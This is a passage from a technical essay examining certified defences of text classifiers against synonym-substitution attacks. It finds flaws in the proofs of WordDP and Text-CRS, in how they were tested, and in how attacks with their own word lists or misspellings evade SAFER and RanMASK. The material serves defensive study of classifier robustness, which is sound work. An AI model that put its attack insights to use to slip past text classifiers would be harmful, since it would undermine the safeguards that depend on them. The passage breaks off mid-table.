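4. For each label, average w(Z) times the probability that the classifier gives that label.

This takes n + 1 runs. The weights are the mechanism's probabilities without the normaliser, which is the same for all candidates given one received sentence. Leaving it out multiplies every label's score by the same number, so it doesn't change which label has the highest score. The program then uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute upper and lower limits for each score, and issues a certificate if the highest-scoring label's lower limit is more than e^(2ε) times every other label's upper limit.

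### Candidate sets that don't match

Several steps in the argument conflict with the paper's definitions. These objections are a reading of those definitions, not another research group's published findings.

The most serious problem is that the exponential mechanism is private only if both inputs draw from the same list of outputs, but the defender builds the list around whichever sentence arrives. For example, if a has the synonym a′, b has the synonym b′, and the budget is one substitution, the candidates for "a b" are "a b", "a′ b" and "a b′". If the attacker submits "a′ b", the candidates are "a′ b", "a b" and "a′ b′". Only the original sentence can produce "a b′", so pure ε-privacy would require a positive probability to be at most e^ε times zero, which is impossible for any ε.

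With a longer sentence, this leads to a false certificate. Suppose a sentence has ten words with one synonym each, and the budget is again one. Its candidate set has 11 texts, the sentence itself and ten versions with one word changed. Suppose the base classifier assigns probability 1 to the positive class on these 11 texts and to the negative class on all others. The scores on the original sentence then meet WordDP's condition at any ε, because the runner-up's score is zero.

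Now the attacker replaces the first word. The new candidate set contains the attacked sentence and the original, which the classifier labels positive, and nine sentences with a second word changed, which it labels negative. At ε = 1, each positive candidate has a weight of 2.21 and each negative one has a weight of 1.11. The totals are 4.4 for positive and 10.0 for negative, so the prediction flips despite the certificate.

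The same gap is easier to see when ε is zero. All weights are then equal, e^(2ε) is 1, and WordDP would certify any sentence with a winner against every attack within the budget, but the ten-word sentence is a counterexample.

Wang and colleagues could answer that privacy is meant to hold over one fixed set, the candidates of the clean sentence, and their proof uses that set for both sentences. But a defender who receives an attacked sentence doesn't know the original and can only build the set around the words it contains, so under that reading the theorem would describe a classifier that nobody can run.

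The effect of the mismatch depends on how much of the text the budget covers. IMDB reviews average 215 words according to Zhang and colleagues, and the WordDP experiments used budgets such as 20 and 40. Suppose every word in a 215-word review has four synonyms and the budget is 40. About 94% of the candidates then change exactly 40 words. If the attacker replaces one word, these candidates remain in the set only if they also change that word, as 40 out of 215 do. Candidates with fewer changes all remain, so the sets before and after the substitution share about 23% of their members. By SAFER's reasoning, the overlap loss would be 0.77 after one substitution, far above the limit of one half.

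Zhang and colleagues report that AG News stories average 43 words, so an attacker with a budget of 40 words can change nearly the whole story. If every word belongs to a closed group of five synonyms, no permitted attack removes more than about 0.5% of the candidates. A small δ would account for this loss, so the theorem is nearly right for short texts with large budgets.

SAFER avoids the problem because it draws each word independently from its own list and doesn't cap the number of changes in a copy. The cap makes WordDP's candidate sets so different, because a copy that already has 40 changes can't also include one made by the attacker.

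### When the attacker may change every word

The candidate sets match exactly if the attacker may change every word (R = L) and the synonym sets are closed, meaning that all the words in a set have that same synonym set. Wang and colleagues assume closed sets, while Ye and colleagues assume only that synonymy is symmetric.

If both conditions hold, an attack doesn't change the set of candidates. A uniform average over them then gives every version of the sentence the same label, as SAFER does when each list contains its whole chain, and proving this doesn't require a privacy argument.

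WordDP's weights make matters worse here because they make the average depend on the received sentence again. Suppose the classifier is certain about every candidate and labels 60% of them positive. A uniform average gives positive a score of 0.6 whichever candidate is received. With ε = 1, WordDP gives a candidate that agrees with the received sentence about twice the weight of one that disagrees. If the classifier labels the received sentence positive, positive gets 75% of the total weight. If the attacker instead submits a candidate that the classifier labels negative, positive falls to 43% and the prediction becomes negative. WordDP wouldn't have certified this sentence, because 0.75 is below the required 0.88, but the uniform average would have stayed positive under the attack.

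Closed sets are also unrealistic. Wang and colleagues suggest building the sets from GloVe vectors, but this produces chains. In the five-word chain used earlier, replacing a with b changes the candidate set even with an unlimited budget. Merging each chain into one closed set would make the candidate sets match, but it would also lose information, which is why Jia and colleagues rejected the idea.

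### The distance and the normaliser

Where the candidate sets do match, two further errors in the proof turn out to be harmless.

One problem is that the L1 distance between two lists of probabilities can reach 2, not just 1. If the classifier gives X probabilities of 1 and 0 and Z probabilities of 0 and 1, the absolute differences add up to 2. The utility can then drop to e^(−2), about 0.135, so the true sensitivity is 0.865 instead of 0.632. Using 0.632 in the formula gives the exponential mechanism a privacy parameter of about 1.37ε. Halving the distance or using the larger sensitivity would fix this.

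The other error is in the step from the exact mechanism to the weighted average. The proof multiplies the exact scores by the normaliser ρ divided by the number of candidates, and treats this factor as the same for the original and attacked sentences. But ρ is a sum of weights that depend on f(X), so it changes with the received sentence. In the example with 60% positive candidates, the average weight is 1.77 when the received sentence looks positive and 1.55 when it looks negative.

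The lemma that this step is meant to prove still holds, for a simpler reason. An attack can change the weight of one candidate by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) if the sensitivity is right. The unnormalised score is a sum of these weights times fixed probabilities, so it changes by at most e^(ε/2) as well. The winner can lose that factor and the runner-up can gain it, which gives the condition

p_A > e^ε · p_B

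This condition is easier to meet than the published one. With two labels and ε = 1, it lowers the score needed from 0.88 to 0.73. It also applies to the normalised scores, because the normaliser multiplies every label's score for a given sentence by the same factor, which cancels when the defender compares them.

*A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* credits David Durfee and Ryan Rogers with observing that "bounded range" describes the mechanism's guarantee more precisely than ε-privacy does. Bounded range means that when an input change multiplies each output's probability by some factor, the largest of these factors is at most e^ε times the smallest. The published proof allows the winner's probability to fall by a factor of e^ε while the runner-up's rises by the same factor, but bounded range rules out both happening at once.

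With the uncorrected sensitivity of 0.632, the exponent in the sharper condition becomes 1.37ε, which is still less than 2ε. So if the candidate sets are identical, WordDP's published test is valid for exact scores and somewhat stricter than necessary. But the claim that it works with any budget and with ordinary synonym lists does not hold.

### An interval for the wrong range

The defender estimates the scores from n random candidates, so the certificate also depends on the sampling error. The paper uses the form of Hoeffding's inequality for numbers between 0 and 1, which suits the scores of Lecuyer and colleagues because they are probabilities. WordDP's samples are probabilities multiplied by weights that can be as large as e^(0.791ε), so the samples can exceed 1.

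| ε | Largest weight | Extra copies needed for the claimed precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 2.2 times as many |
| 1 | 2.21 | 4.9 times as many |
| 1.5 | 3.28 | 10.7 times as many |

Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the samples, so the printed margin is too narrow by the factor in the middle column. For a two-label task with an intended error rate of 1%, the inequality guarantees only a rate below 26% at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1 the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Using more copies doesn't lower these limits while the formula stays the same, because the margin shrinks along with the sampling error. The actual error rate is probably much lower, since Hoeffding's inequality is cautious when the votes are lopsided, but a certificate can rely only on the guaranteed limit.

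The defender can easily repair this by multiplying the margin by the largest weight and classifying more copies to make up for it. The formula for the estimate also needs a division by n, because the paper prints it as a sum but the proof treats it as an average.

### What other researchers have written

There is little published criticism of WordDP. Zhang and colleagues object that WordDP and SAFER assume uniformly distributed synonyms, which they call impractical, and that both methods measure an attack only by the number of words replaced. The first objection fits SAFER better, because WordDP reweights its copies, though by the classifier's output and not by how close the words are in meaning. Zhang and colleagues did not examine WordDP's proof or include the method in their experiments. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes the certificate without testing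 it. No paper seems to have challenged the proof, and Wang and colleagues don't seem to have published a correction.

The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the proof is sound, because errors of this type have gone unnoticed before. Bollegala and colleagues recount two cases in which Habernal found that a method for making text private didn't satisfy its stated guarantee. The methods were AdePT, which rewrites text with a neural network, and DPText, which adds noise to a numerical representation of the text.

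Wang and colleagues also claim to be the first to connect differential privacy with adversarial robustness in text. *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* (2020) had already used private word substitution as a defence. It made four versions of each training text by altering every word with a private mechanism, and kept the original label. WordDP may still be the first method to use this connection to certify individual sentences.

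### Accuracy under attack

The experiments used a small recurrent network (an LSTM with one layer of 128 units), whose clean accuracy was 88.4% on IMDB and 91.8% on AG News. The attack was PWWS, which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, ranks the words by their influence on the prediction, and picks the replacements that change the predicted probability most. The main comparison also includes DNE, a defence that mixes each word's vector with those of its synonyms in random proportions.

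| Method | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.172 | 0.194 |
| IBP (Jia and colleagues) | 0.722 | 0.823 |
| DNE | 0.823 | 0.909 |
| SAFER | 0.727 | 0.647 |
| WordDP | 0.972 | 0.719 |

WordDP scores higher than SAFER on both datasets and has the highest score on IMDB, but the scores are different measures. According to the paper's description, the other defences' figures are conventional accuracy, the share of all attacked texts that a method labels correctly. The WordDP figure is conditional accuracy, which counts only attacked texts whose clean originals had a certificate. This leaves out the hard cases, because a text with a certificate has a large majority for one label. It is unclear which kind of accuracy SAFER's figure is, because elsewhere Wang and colleagues say they reran SAFER to measure its certified and conditional accuracy.

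WordDP's row also gives its highest conditional accuracy across settings. Raising ε increases conditional accuracy but reduces the number of certificates, which falls to nearly zero on IMDB at about ε = 1.5. The best score may therefore come from a setting that certifies few reviews. A separate plot of both quantities is stronger evidence for WordDP. With budgets of 20 and 40, it outperformed SAFER in both conditional accuracy and the share of texts certified. Part of that advantage may come from the flaw in the certificate, which doesn't account for candidates that the two sentences don't share.

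The AG News result is also hard to reconcile with the guarantee. Wang and colleagues report that the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy is close to 100%, so nearly all the certified stories had the right label before the attack. If the certificates are valid and the attack uses only permitted synonyms, the attacked versions must keep those labels, and conditional accuracy must also be close to 100%. It was 0.972 on IMDB, but on AG News more than a quarter of the attacked versions got a wrong label.

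The published figures don't distinguish between two possible explanations. Some certificates may be false, or PWWS may have used words outside the certified synonym sets, since it draws on WordNet while the paper describes sets based on GloVe. Wang and colleagues kept only attacks within the budget, but the budget limits the number of replaced words, not the choice of replacements. If SAFER's 0.647 is also a conditional accuracy, it supports the second explanation, because SAFER's proof doesn't have WordDP's flaw.

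WordDP's clean accuracy of nearly 100% is puzzling, because the network it is built on scores 88.4% and 91.8%. Perhaps the test used only texts that the network had already labelled correctly, which is common in attack experiments. If so, WordDP's certified accuracies aren't comparable with the 81.16% that Ye and colleagues report for a random sample of reviews.

### Certificates that rise with the budget

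On AG News, WordDP's certified accuracy was higher for larger budgets in most settings. This is possible because the budget sets how many words WordDP's copies may change, so each budget has a different smoothed classifier. A single classifier's certified accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a certificate against 40 substitutions also covers every attack with 20. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the additional randomness, which they say makes the outputs harder to tell apart.

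But the budget doesn't appear in WordDP's condition, which contains only ε and the scores. SAFER's condition gets stricter as the budget grows, whereas a larger budget makes WordDP's condition harder to satisfy only if the more heavily altered copies lower the winner's score. Wang and colleagues say the opposite when discussing a test with a fixed attack strength of 40 words, claiming that a larger certified budget makes the condition harder to satisfy.

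In another test, accuracy rose when the attacker was allowed more substitutions. Wang and colleagues think this is because the texts on which PWWS needs many substitutions are harder to attack and easier to defend. PWWS with a limit of 40 words is therefore not the strongest possible attack with 40 changes, and accuracy under PWWS doesn't show how the classifier would do against the strongest one.

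### Seconds per text

Wang and colleagues also report a large advantage in speed. The times are averages for certifying one text and producing its prediction.

| Method | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 230.35 s | 96.68 s |
| WordDP | 6.25 s | 3.21 s |

The ratios are 37 and 30. At these speeds, 1,250 reviews would take SAFER 80 hours and WordDP just over two hours. Wang and colleagues attribute SAFER's slowness to the step that intersects the word lists of the original and attacked words.

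The defender can compute the overlaps before any text arrives and store them. Certifying a text then means looking up one number per word, sorting the numbers, and multiplying the R smallest, which takes negligible time compared with thousands of runs of a neural network. With stored overlaps, SAFER needs n runs of the base classifier and WordDP needs n + 1, so the two methods should take about the same time for equal sample sizes. The measured gap therefore comes from how the researchers ran SAFER.

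## Making closer synonyms more likely

WordDP gives higher probability to copies that the base classifier scores similarly to the received sentence, regardless of what their words mean. Zhang and colleagues' Text-CRS gives higher probability to replacement words close in meaning to the originals.

SAFER draws uniformly from its lists, so a close synonym is no more likely to enter a copy than a distant one. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. For example, the synonyms of "good" include both "excellent" and "admirable", but the vector for "excellent" is closer, so they argue that it should be the more likely replacement. They blame the uniform assumption for the low certified accuracy of earlier methods. This explanation is plausible, since SAFER's accuracy fell when longer lists included more distant words.

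### From uniform draws to a staircase

Text-CRS sorts each word's synonyms by cosine similarity to the word. The word itself has rank 0, its closest synonym rank 1, and so on. The defender then draws a rank from a staircase distribution, in which each rank is e^ε times as likely as the next. In the paper's example, ε is 1, "excellent" has rank 1 and "admirable" has rank 4, so "excellent" is about 20 times as likely as "admirable".

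In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues use a much gentler slope, setting ε to 5/s, where s is the number of words on the list. For a list of 100 words, ε is 0.05, so the word at rank 1 is only 16% more likely to be drawn than the word at rank 4. The difference is still large over the whole list. The 20 closest words, counting the original, are drawn 64% of the time, compared with 20% under uniform sampling. The most distant 50 are drawn 8% of the time instead of 50%, and the original word stays in place 4.9% of the time instead of 1%.

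The staircase distribution comes from work on privacy. The usual way to make a numerical answer private is to add Laplace noise, whose probability density falls smoothly on both sides of zero. In *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, Geng and Viswanath (2012) proved that a density with flat steps adds the least noise for a given ε, under mild conditions. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) still uses staircase noise. It draws a random sign, then a step number, and then a position within the step.

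Staircase noise has a large advantage over Laplace noise only when ε is large. At ε ≈ 10 it is about 15 times smaller on average, but as ε approaches 0 the two become equally good. Text-CRS uses values of 0.1 or less. Geng and Viswanath also show that for whole-number answers that one person's record can change by at most 1, the geometric distribution is best, with each step having a fixed fraction of the previous step's probability. With the settings in the Text-CRS experiments, the ranks also follow a geometric distribution, cut off at the end of the list. Any benefit therefore comes from favouring close words, and a simpler description would work equally well.

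### A radius measured in ranks

Let p_A be a lower bound on the winner's vote share and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. Text-CRS certifies the prediction against every attack whose ranks add up to no more than

radius = the larger of (1/2ε)·log(p_A/p_B) and −(1/ε)·log(1 − p_A + p_B)

where log is the natural logarithm. If an attacker replaces one word with its third-closest synonym and another with its fifth-closest, the attack costs 8.

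Both formulas depend on the claim that an attack of d ranks changes the probability of any copy by a factor of at most e^(εd). In the first, the winner's share can shrink by that factor while the runner-up's grows by it. This is WordDP's condition with εd in place of ε. The second applies the limit to the share of copies that the winner doesn't get, 1 − p_A. That share can grow to at most e^(εd)·(1 − p_A), so the winner keeps at least 1 − e^(εd)·(1 − p_A).

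For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the first formula gives 1.1/ε and the second gives 1.6/ε. The radius is the larger value, which is 1.6 at ε = 1, enough for one swap with the nearest synonym, and 16.1 at ε = 0.1. With two labels, the second formula always gives the larger radius. With more labels, the first can give the larger radius, for example when the top two shares are 0.5 and 0.05. But the published certification program estimates only p_A and abstains unless it exceeds one half, so it appears to use 1 − p_A for the runner-up, and the first formula then never increases the radius.

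A radius of 16 covers 16 swaps with the nearest synonym, four swaps at rank 4, or one swap at rank 16. If the three replacements that TextFooler made in the review about the estranged characters had ranks 3, 5 and 8, they would add up to 16, the most this radius covers. SAFER's guarantee with R = L has no such limit, because the attacker may replace every word with any member of its synonym set.

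To match that guarantee, the radius must cover the most distant synonym of every word at once. A review with 33 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each needs a radius of 264 ranks. Zhang and colleagues classify 100,000 copies of each text and accept a 0.1% risk of error. With these settings, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most 89 with lists of 50 words, 178 with 100 and 444 with 250. Only the 250-word lists could certify this review against every combination of synonyms, and the winning class would need more than 99.7% of the votes.

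The paper illustrates a radius of 200 with a 50-word sentence in which the attacker can replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms. With lists of 250 synonyms, certifying this radius requires a vote share above 99%.

Favouring close words doesn't automatically enlarge the certificate, even if the theorem holds. Suppose all words lie on a line, and replacing a word with its k-th neighbour moves its list along by k places. With 100 words per list, the largest total shift that each kind of draw can certify depends on the vote:

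| Winner's vote share | Uniform draws | Staircase draws |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 ranks | 32 ranks |
| 95% | 45 ranks | 46 ranks |
| 99% | 49 ranks | 78 ranks |

When the vote is below about 95%, uniform draws give a larger radius than Text-CRS for the same vote. To make up the difference, Text-CRS has to produce copies that the base classifier labels correctly more often.

### The list for "excellent"

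The table and the proof of the Text-CRS radius both rely on the assumption that replacing a word shifts its list along a line. The proof describes the original sentence by a set of ranks, and the attacked sentence by the same ranks shifted by the attacker's swaps. Under this assumption, after a swap from "good" to "excellent", the defender would still draw from the list for "good", with the centre one place further along. But a defender who receives "excellent" builds a new list, sorted by similarity to "excellent".

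*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) had already set out the condition that such a proof needs, in work on images. Applying a transformation twice must give the same result as applying it once with another setting. Blurring meets this condition because the amounts of blur add up, but rotation fails it because each turn interpolates between pixels. Turning an image by 15 degrees twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30 degrees once, so Li and colleagues bound the interpolation error separately. Zhang and colleagues cite this work, but their appendix neither proves the condition for synonym lists nor bounds the error when it fails.

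The condition can fail badly even when both words have exactly the same 50 synonyms. Suppose that their vectors lie in a plane, and that a chain contains only these invented positions:

| Words | Angle from "good" | Rank for "good" | Rank for "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0° | 0 | 39 |
| "excellent" | 10° | 1 | 0 |
| 10 milder words | 11° to 12° on the other side | 2 to 11 | 40 to 49 |
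| 38 stronger words | 13° to 19°, beyond "excellent" | 12 to 49 | 1 to 38 |

Suppose the base classifier labels one-word texts "satisfied" for the first three rows and "delighted" for the last. With ε = 0.1, as in the experiments with 50 words, "satisfied" gets 70% of the votes on "good". The radius is 5.2, and replacing "good" with "excellent" counts as a change of only 1, so the certificate covers the swap. But on "excellent" the stronger words move to the front of the list, so "satisfied" gets only 11% and the prediction flips despite the certificate.

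The proof allows each word's probability to change by a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.11, but the probabilities of the milder words change by a factor of e^3.8, about 45. SAFER with K = 50 draws uniformly from the same 50 words in both cases, so its vote can't change.

Another difficulty is that when the synonym lists contain different words, a copy may be possible for the attacked sentence but impossible for the original. The ratio of its probability under the attacked sentence to that under the original is then infinite. The proof leaves out these copies, although SAFER's overlap loss is meant to account for them.

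These objections follow from the definitions in the paper. Other published criticism concerns parts of the method other than the synonym certificate. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) left Text-CRS out of the experiments in *CERT-ED* because they calculated that its certificates against inserted and deleted words guarantee nothing for texts longer than two words.

A defender could keep the ranked draws and repair the guarantee with SAFER's argument. Given a word x and a synonym x′, the defender takes the smaller of each word's probabilities of being drawn for x and for x′, then adds these up over all words. This sum replaces the overlap, and the rest of SAFER's proof is unchanged. In the example the sum is 0.40, so the overlap loss is 0.60 and the defender correctly can't certify the text. But when a chain is short enough to fit on one list, the overlap is lower under ranked draws than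 the 1 that uniform draws give, because each word puts a different part of the chain first.

### Eighteen comparisons with SAFER

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on AG News, Amazon reviews (here with only two labels) and IMDB. They used a recurrent network (LSTM) and BERT as base classifiers and tested them on 500 texts from each collection. Both methods used the same lists, which had 50, 100 and 250 words for low, medium and high noise. Each cell gives certified accuracy in percent, first for SAFER, then for Text-CRS.

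| Texts and network | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 86.4 / 88.8 | 85.2 / 88.6 | 83.2 / 87.0 |
| AG News, BERT | 92.0 / 92.8 | 89.2 / 92.0 | 87.2 / 91.2 |
| Amazon, LSTM | 82.8 / 82.6 | 80.0 / 82.4 | 80.2 / 83.6 |
| Amazon, BERT | 90.2 / 93.6 | 86.4 / 90.2 | 86.2 / 87.6 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 77.8 / 84.0 | 77.6 / 81.6 | 77.0 / 78.8 |
| IMDB, BERT | 86.4 / 89.6 | 82.8 / 83.6 | 75.8 / 78.8 |

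Text-CRS is ahead in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by 2.8 points on average. Many of the individual leads are within the sampling error for 500 texts, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's claim that Text-CRS beats both SAFER and Zhao and colleagues' method in every setting is slightly too strong. SAFER is 0.2 points ahead on Amazon with the LSTM and 50 words, and Zhao and colleagues' method reaches 84.0% on IMDB with BERT at the highest noise level, compared with 78.8% for Text-CRS.

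The table probably reflects accuracy more than guarantees. It gives no radius, and the certification program accepts any text whose winning share is provably above one half. With lists of 50 words, a share of 51% gives a radius of 0.2, which doesn't cover a single swap. SAFER's column seems to use a similarly weak standard. Its score drops in all six rows when the lists grow from 50 to 100 words, as clean accuracy tends to do, whereas the CNN that Ye and colleagues certified against changes to every word scored almost four points higher at 100 than at 50.

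On that reading, the results support the original objection, since copies with closer synonyms are easier to classify. The results don't depend on the flawed theorem, but they don't show that ranked draws increase the number of substitutions that can be certified. The paper's separate plots show certified accuracy falling as the radius grows and then dropping abruptly to zero, as expected, because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius.

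In a second test, Zhang and colleagues used 500 texts from each setting that TextFooler had already altered to fool the undefended networks, which therefore scored 0%. SAFER averaged 86.5% and Text-CRS 88.0%. The paper's introduction reports a much larger improvement over earlier methods, 64%, but that figure is an average over five kinds of attack, with SAFER scored as zero on the four that don't use substitution.

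### Real distances instead of ranks

Ranks cause trouble partly because they aren't distances. In the example, "excellent" is first in line for "good", but "good" is only 39th for "excellent". *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* uses the actual distance d(x, x′) between two words' vectors. Its condition, called metric differential privacy, is that for any words x and x′ and any output y,

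P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · P[M(x′) = y]

where M is the random replacement procedure. Ordinary differential privacy applies one limit to all neighbours. Here, close words must have nearly the same replacement probabilities, while distant words may differ more.

The usual way to meet this condition is to add a random vector to the word's vector and pick the word nearest to the result. In crowded parts of the vocabulary, this often picks unrelated words. The paper's alternative, the truncated Gumbel mechanism, works in four steps:

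1. Draw a number k at random, with a mean equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size (about 10.8 for IMDB).
2. Take the k words nearest to the original, including the original itself.
3. Add noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to each word's distance, within fixed limits.
4. Choose the word with the smallest result.

About once in 48,000 draws, k covers the entire vocabulary, so any word can still be chosen as a replacement. In 1,000 runs per word on IMDB, the mechanism produced at most about 20 different replacements for a word, while the older method could produce nearly 1,000.

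A vote over such copies could in principle support a certificate measured in distance, but the paper's proof requires ε to be at least 106.73 on IMDB. At that ε, swapping even the two closest words, which are 0.2208 apart, could change a probability by a factor of e^23.6, about 17 billion. With two labels and a 1% risk, certifying one such swap would take about 160 billion copies, all with the same label.

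The paper doesn't attempt this. It uses the mechanism to add altered reviews to the training data, and the resulting network labels each text once, without a vote. A genetic algorithm then attacked the network with substitutes drawn from the same mechanism. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the attacked IMDB reviews for this network and for one trained with IBP.

| Natural logarithm of ε | IBP | Training on altered text |
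|---|---|---|
| 4.67 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| 14 | 47.4 | 43.3 |
| 23 | 70.9 | 71.8 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

The eight-point lead in the last row matches the difference in clean accuracy, 89.0% against 81.0%, so the attack barely hurt either network. At that setting ε is about 5 × 10²¹, which makes the privacy guarantee meaningless. The paper calls a model "certified robust" if it withstands a preset number of attacks, but that proves nothing about substitutions the search didn't try. When the attacker drew words from the older vector-noise mechanism at ε = 80, the network trained with reviews altered by that mechanism scored 32.1%, and the IBP network scored 78.5%.

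## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

SAFER's proof doesn't have the gaps that weaken the WordDP and Text-CRS certificates, but a valid SAFER certificate still guarantees less than a reader might expect.

### The scope of one certificate

If the defender certifies the review about the estranged characters as negative, the smoothed classifier returns "negative" for every version of it that an attacker can make by replacing up to R words with others from their synonym sets. The defender accepts a 1% risk of issuing the certificate wrongly.

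The certificate applies only to this review. If the attacker deletes "totally", the review has 11 words instead of 12, which no substitution can produce, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Another review needs its own 5,000 copies and test. The certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB comes from certifying reviews individually, and it doesn't carry over to news stories or other kinds of film reviews.

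The proof covers the vote over all possible copies, so a defender who samples too few copies of an attacked sentence can still get the wrong label, even when the certificate is valid.

The certificate covers TextFooler's version of the review only if all three replacements are on the attacker's list. If "engineered" has a cosine similarity of 0.79 to "contrived", below the 0.8 threshold, the certificate doesn't cover the sentence, even though the other two replacements are permitted.

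Finally, the proof shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A program that calls every review positive would receive a certificate for this negative one. Ye and colleagues' definition of certified robustness also requires the prediction to match the true label, which researchers can check in an experiment because they know the true labels. A defender who receives an unlabelled review can prove only that the prediction won't change.

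### When the received sentence is already an attack

In an experiment, the researchers certify a clean sentence and then consider how an attacker could change it, but when the classifier is in use, the defender sees only the sentence the attacker has already changed.

Let X be the original sentence and X′ the version that arrives after an attacker makes at most R listed substitutions. If the defender certifies X′, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every sentence within R listed substitutions of X′. When synonymy is symmetric, these sentences include X, because a listed substitution can undo each of the attacker's changes. So if the attack changed the label, the defender can't certify X′, except through statistical error.

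If the synonym list is not symmetric, certifying the text the defender receives does not guarantee that the original text had the same label. Suppose an attacker may replace u with v but not v with u. The only synonym of v besides itself is w, and v and w share the perturbation set {v, w, z}, so the overlap for v is 1. The perturbation set of u is {u, s, t}. The base classifier labels v, w and z positive and u, s and t negative. If the attacker changes the one-word text "u" to "v", the vote is unanimously positive and the defender certifies the label, although the vote on "u" would be unanimously negative. If the list were symmetric, u would be a synonym of v, the overlap for v would be 0, and the defender would issue no certificate. A list of each word's eight nearest neighbours, like that of Jia and colleagues, can contain one-way links.

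With symmetric synonym lists, the defender can flag any text that has no certificate and send it to a person. An attacker who only swaps listed synonyms then either fails to change the label or gets the text flagged. If SAFER with BERT certifies 87.35% of clean reviews correctly, at most 12.65% of them would cause a false alarm.

Trying many attacks doesn't raise the chance that a clean sentence's certificate is false. But when the defender tests each incoming sentence separately, each attacked sentence has its own chance, up to 1%, of getting a false certificate. An attacker who submits 100 sentences that fool the classifier has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. The real figure is probably much lower, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound.

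### Attackers with lists of their own

The main objection to SAFER is that the defender has to know the attacker's synonym list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this assumption unrealistic, because nobody can force attackers to use a particular list. The attack program TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms per word. Another, BERT-Attack, uses BERT to generate words that suit the sentence, so there is no fixed list for the defender to copy. Other attackers misspell words, such as writing "fo0tba1l" for "football".

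An off-list word doesn't always break the guarantee. If its perturbation set shares 95 of 100 words with the original word's, it does no more harm than a listed synonym with the same overlap. But the certificate doesn't account for it, because the defender left it out of the minimum that defines q_x. A misspelling is worse because it has no word vector, so the defender probably has nothing to replace it with and it stays in every copy. The attacked sentence then shares no copies with the original, and the proof gives no limit on how far the vote can move.

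The alternative that Zeng and colleagues propose, RanMASK, hides a fixed share of the words in each copy and takes a majority vote. Its certificate allows the attacker to change up to a certain number of words in any way at all. They tested it on AG News with RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT:

| Share of words hidden | Clean accuracy | Changed words covered for at least half the stories |
|---|---|---|
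| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 |

News stories contain many words that reveal the topic, so a classifier can still identify it when most of them are hidden, but a short film review may have only one word that reveals the opinion. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words hidden to 83.3% with 70% hidden, and with 90% hidden the network could not learn the task.

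RanMASK's certificate has the same weakness as *CluCERT*'s. It requires p − βΔ > 0.5, where p is the winner's vote share, Δ is the chance that a copy keeps at least one altered word, and β is the winner's share among the copies that do. Zeng and colleagues replaced β with p after finding that the two are nearly equal when the altered positions are random, but an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. In a 43-word story with four words left visible and five altered, Δ is 0.40. If p is 0.85, the approximate test certifies the story, because 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.51. But if every copy that shows an altered word had voted for the winner before the attack, β is 1, and the attack can lower the winner's share to 0.45.

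### Longer lists and a token for unknown words

A defender using SAFER can add words to the synonym sets without invalidating the proof, but each added word can lower the overlap q_x, which makes certificates harder to get. If an attacker may change 21 words, about 10% of an average IMDB review, and all of them have the same overlap, even a unanimous vote needs an overlap of at least about 0.97 to be certified.

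Longer lists also join short chains together, so the overlap falls below 1 for many words where it used to be 1. No fixed list can cover every substitution BERT-Attack might make unless it contains nearly the whole vocabulary. With such a list, the defender could give every word the same perturbation set and certify everything, but the perturbed copies would no longer depend on the words in the sentence.

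Ye and colleagues also suggest another extension, which they call naive. It adds an out-of-vocabulary token, a placeholder for any word the model doesn't know, to every word's synonym set. A misspelling would then count as a listed substitution.

Because synonymy is symmetric, every word becomes a synonym of the token, and the whole vocabulary merges into one chain. The token also needs its own perturbation set of 100 words. If ten words have perturbation sets with nothing in common, each of the token's 100 words can belong to at most one of those sets, so their overlaps with the token's set average at most 0.1. If the rest of the method stays the same, nearly every word in the vocabulary would have an overlap close to zero, and the defender could certify almost nothing.

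The token also wouldn't help against a known word that isn't on the list. If the attacker replaces "contrived" with "majestic", the defender sees an ordinary word and has no reason to treat it as unknown.

A defender could instead replace each word with the placeholder with a fixed probability β and draw a related word the rest of the time. The replacement distributions of any two words would then overlap by at least β, whatever the attacker typed. But β must exceed 0.5 to certify one arbitrary change and 0.87 to certify five. The second figure is close to the 90% of words that RanMASK hides to cover five changes, so the extension mostly turns SAFER into a masking method.

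### SAFER against attacks that ignore its list

Zeng and colleagues attacked SAFER with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which generate their own replacement words, and with DeepWordBug, which replaces, scrambles and deletes characters. They tested 1,000 AG News stories and classified 100 randomly altered copies of the text for each prediction.

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, compared SAFER with their own defence, AdvFooler, which adds random noise inside the network to give attackers inconsistent feedback. They used three attacks, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. TextBugger combines word replacements with character changes. Each attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news story or 10% in an IMDB review, and had up to 50 candidates per word.

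The table gives accuracy under attack in percent, first for the undefended network and then for SAFER.

| Experiment | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Character changes |
|---|---|---|---|
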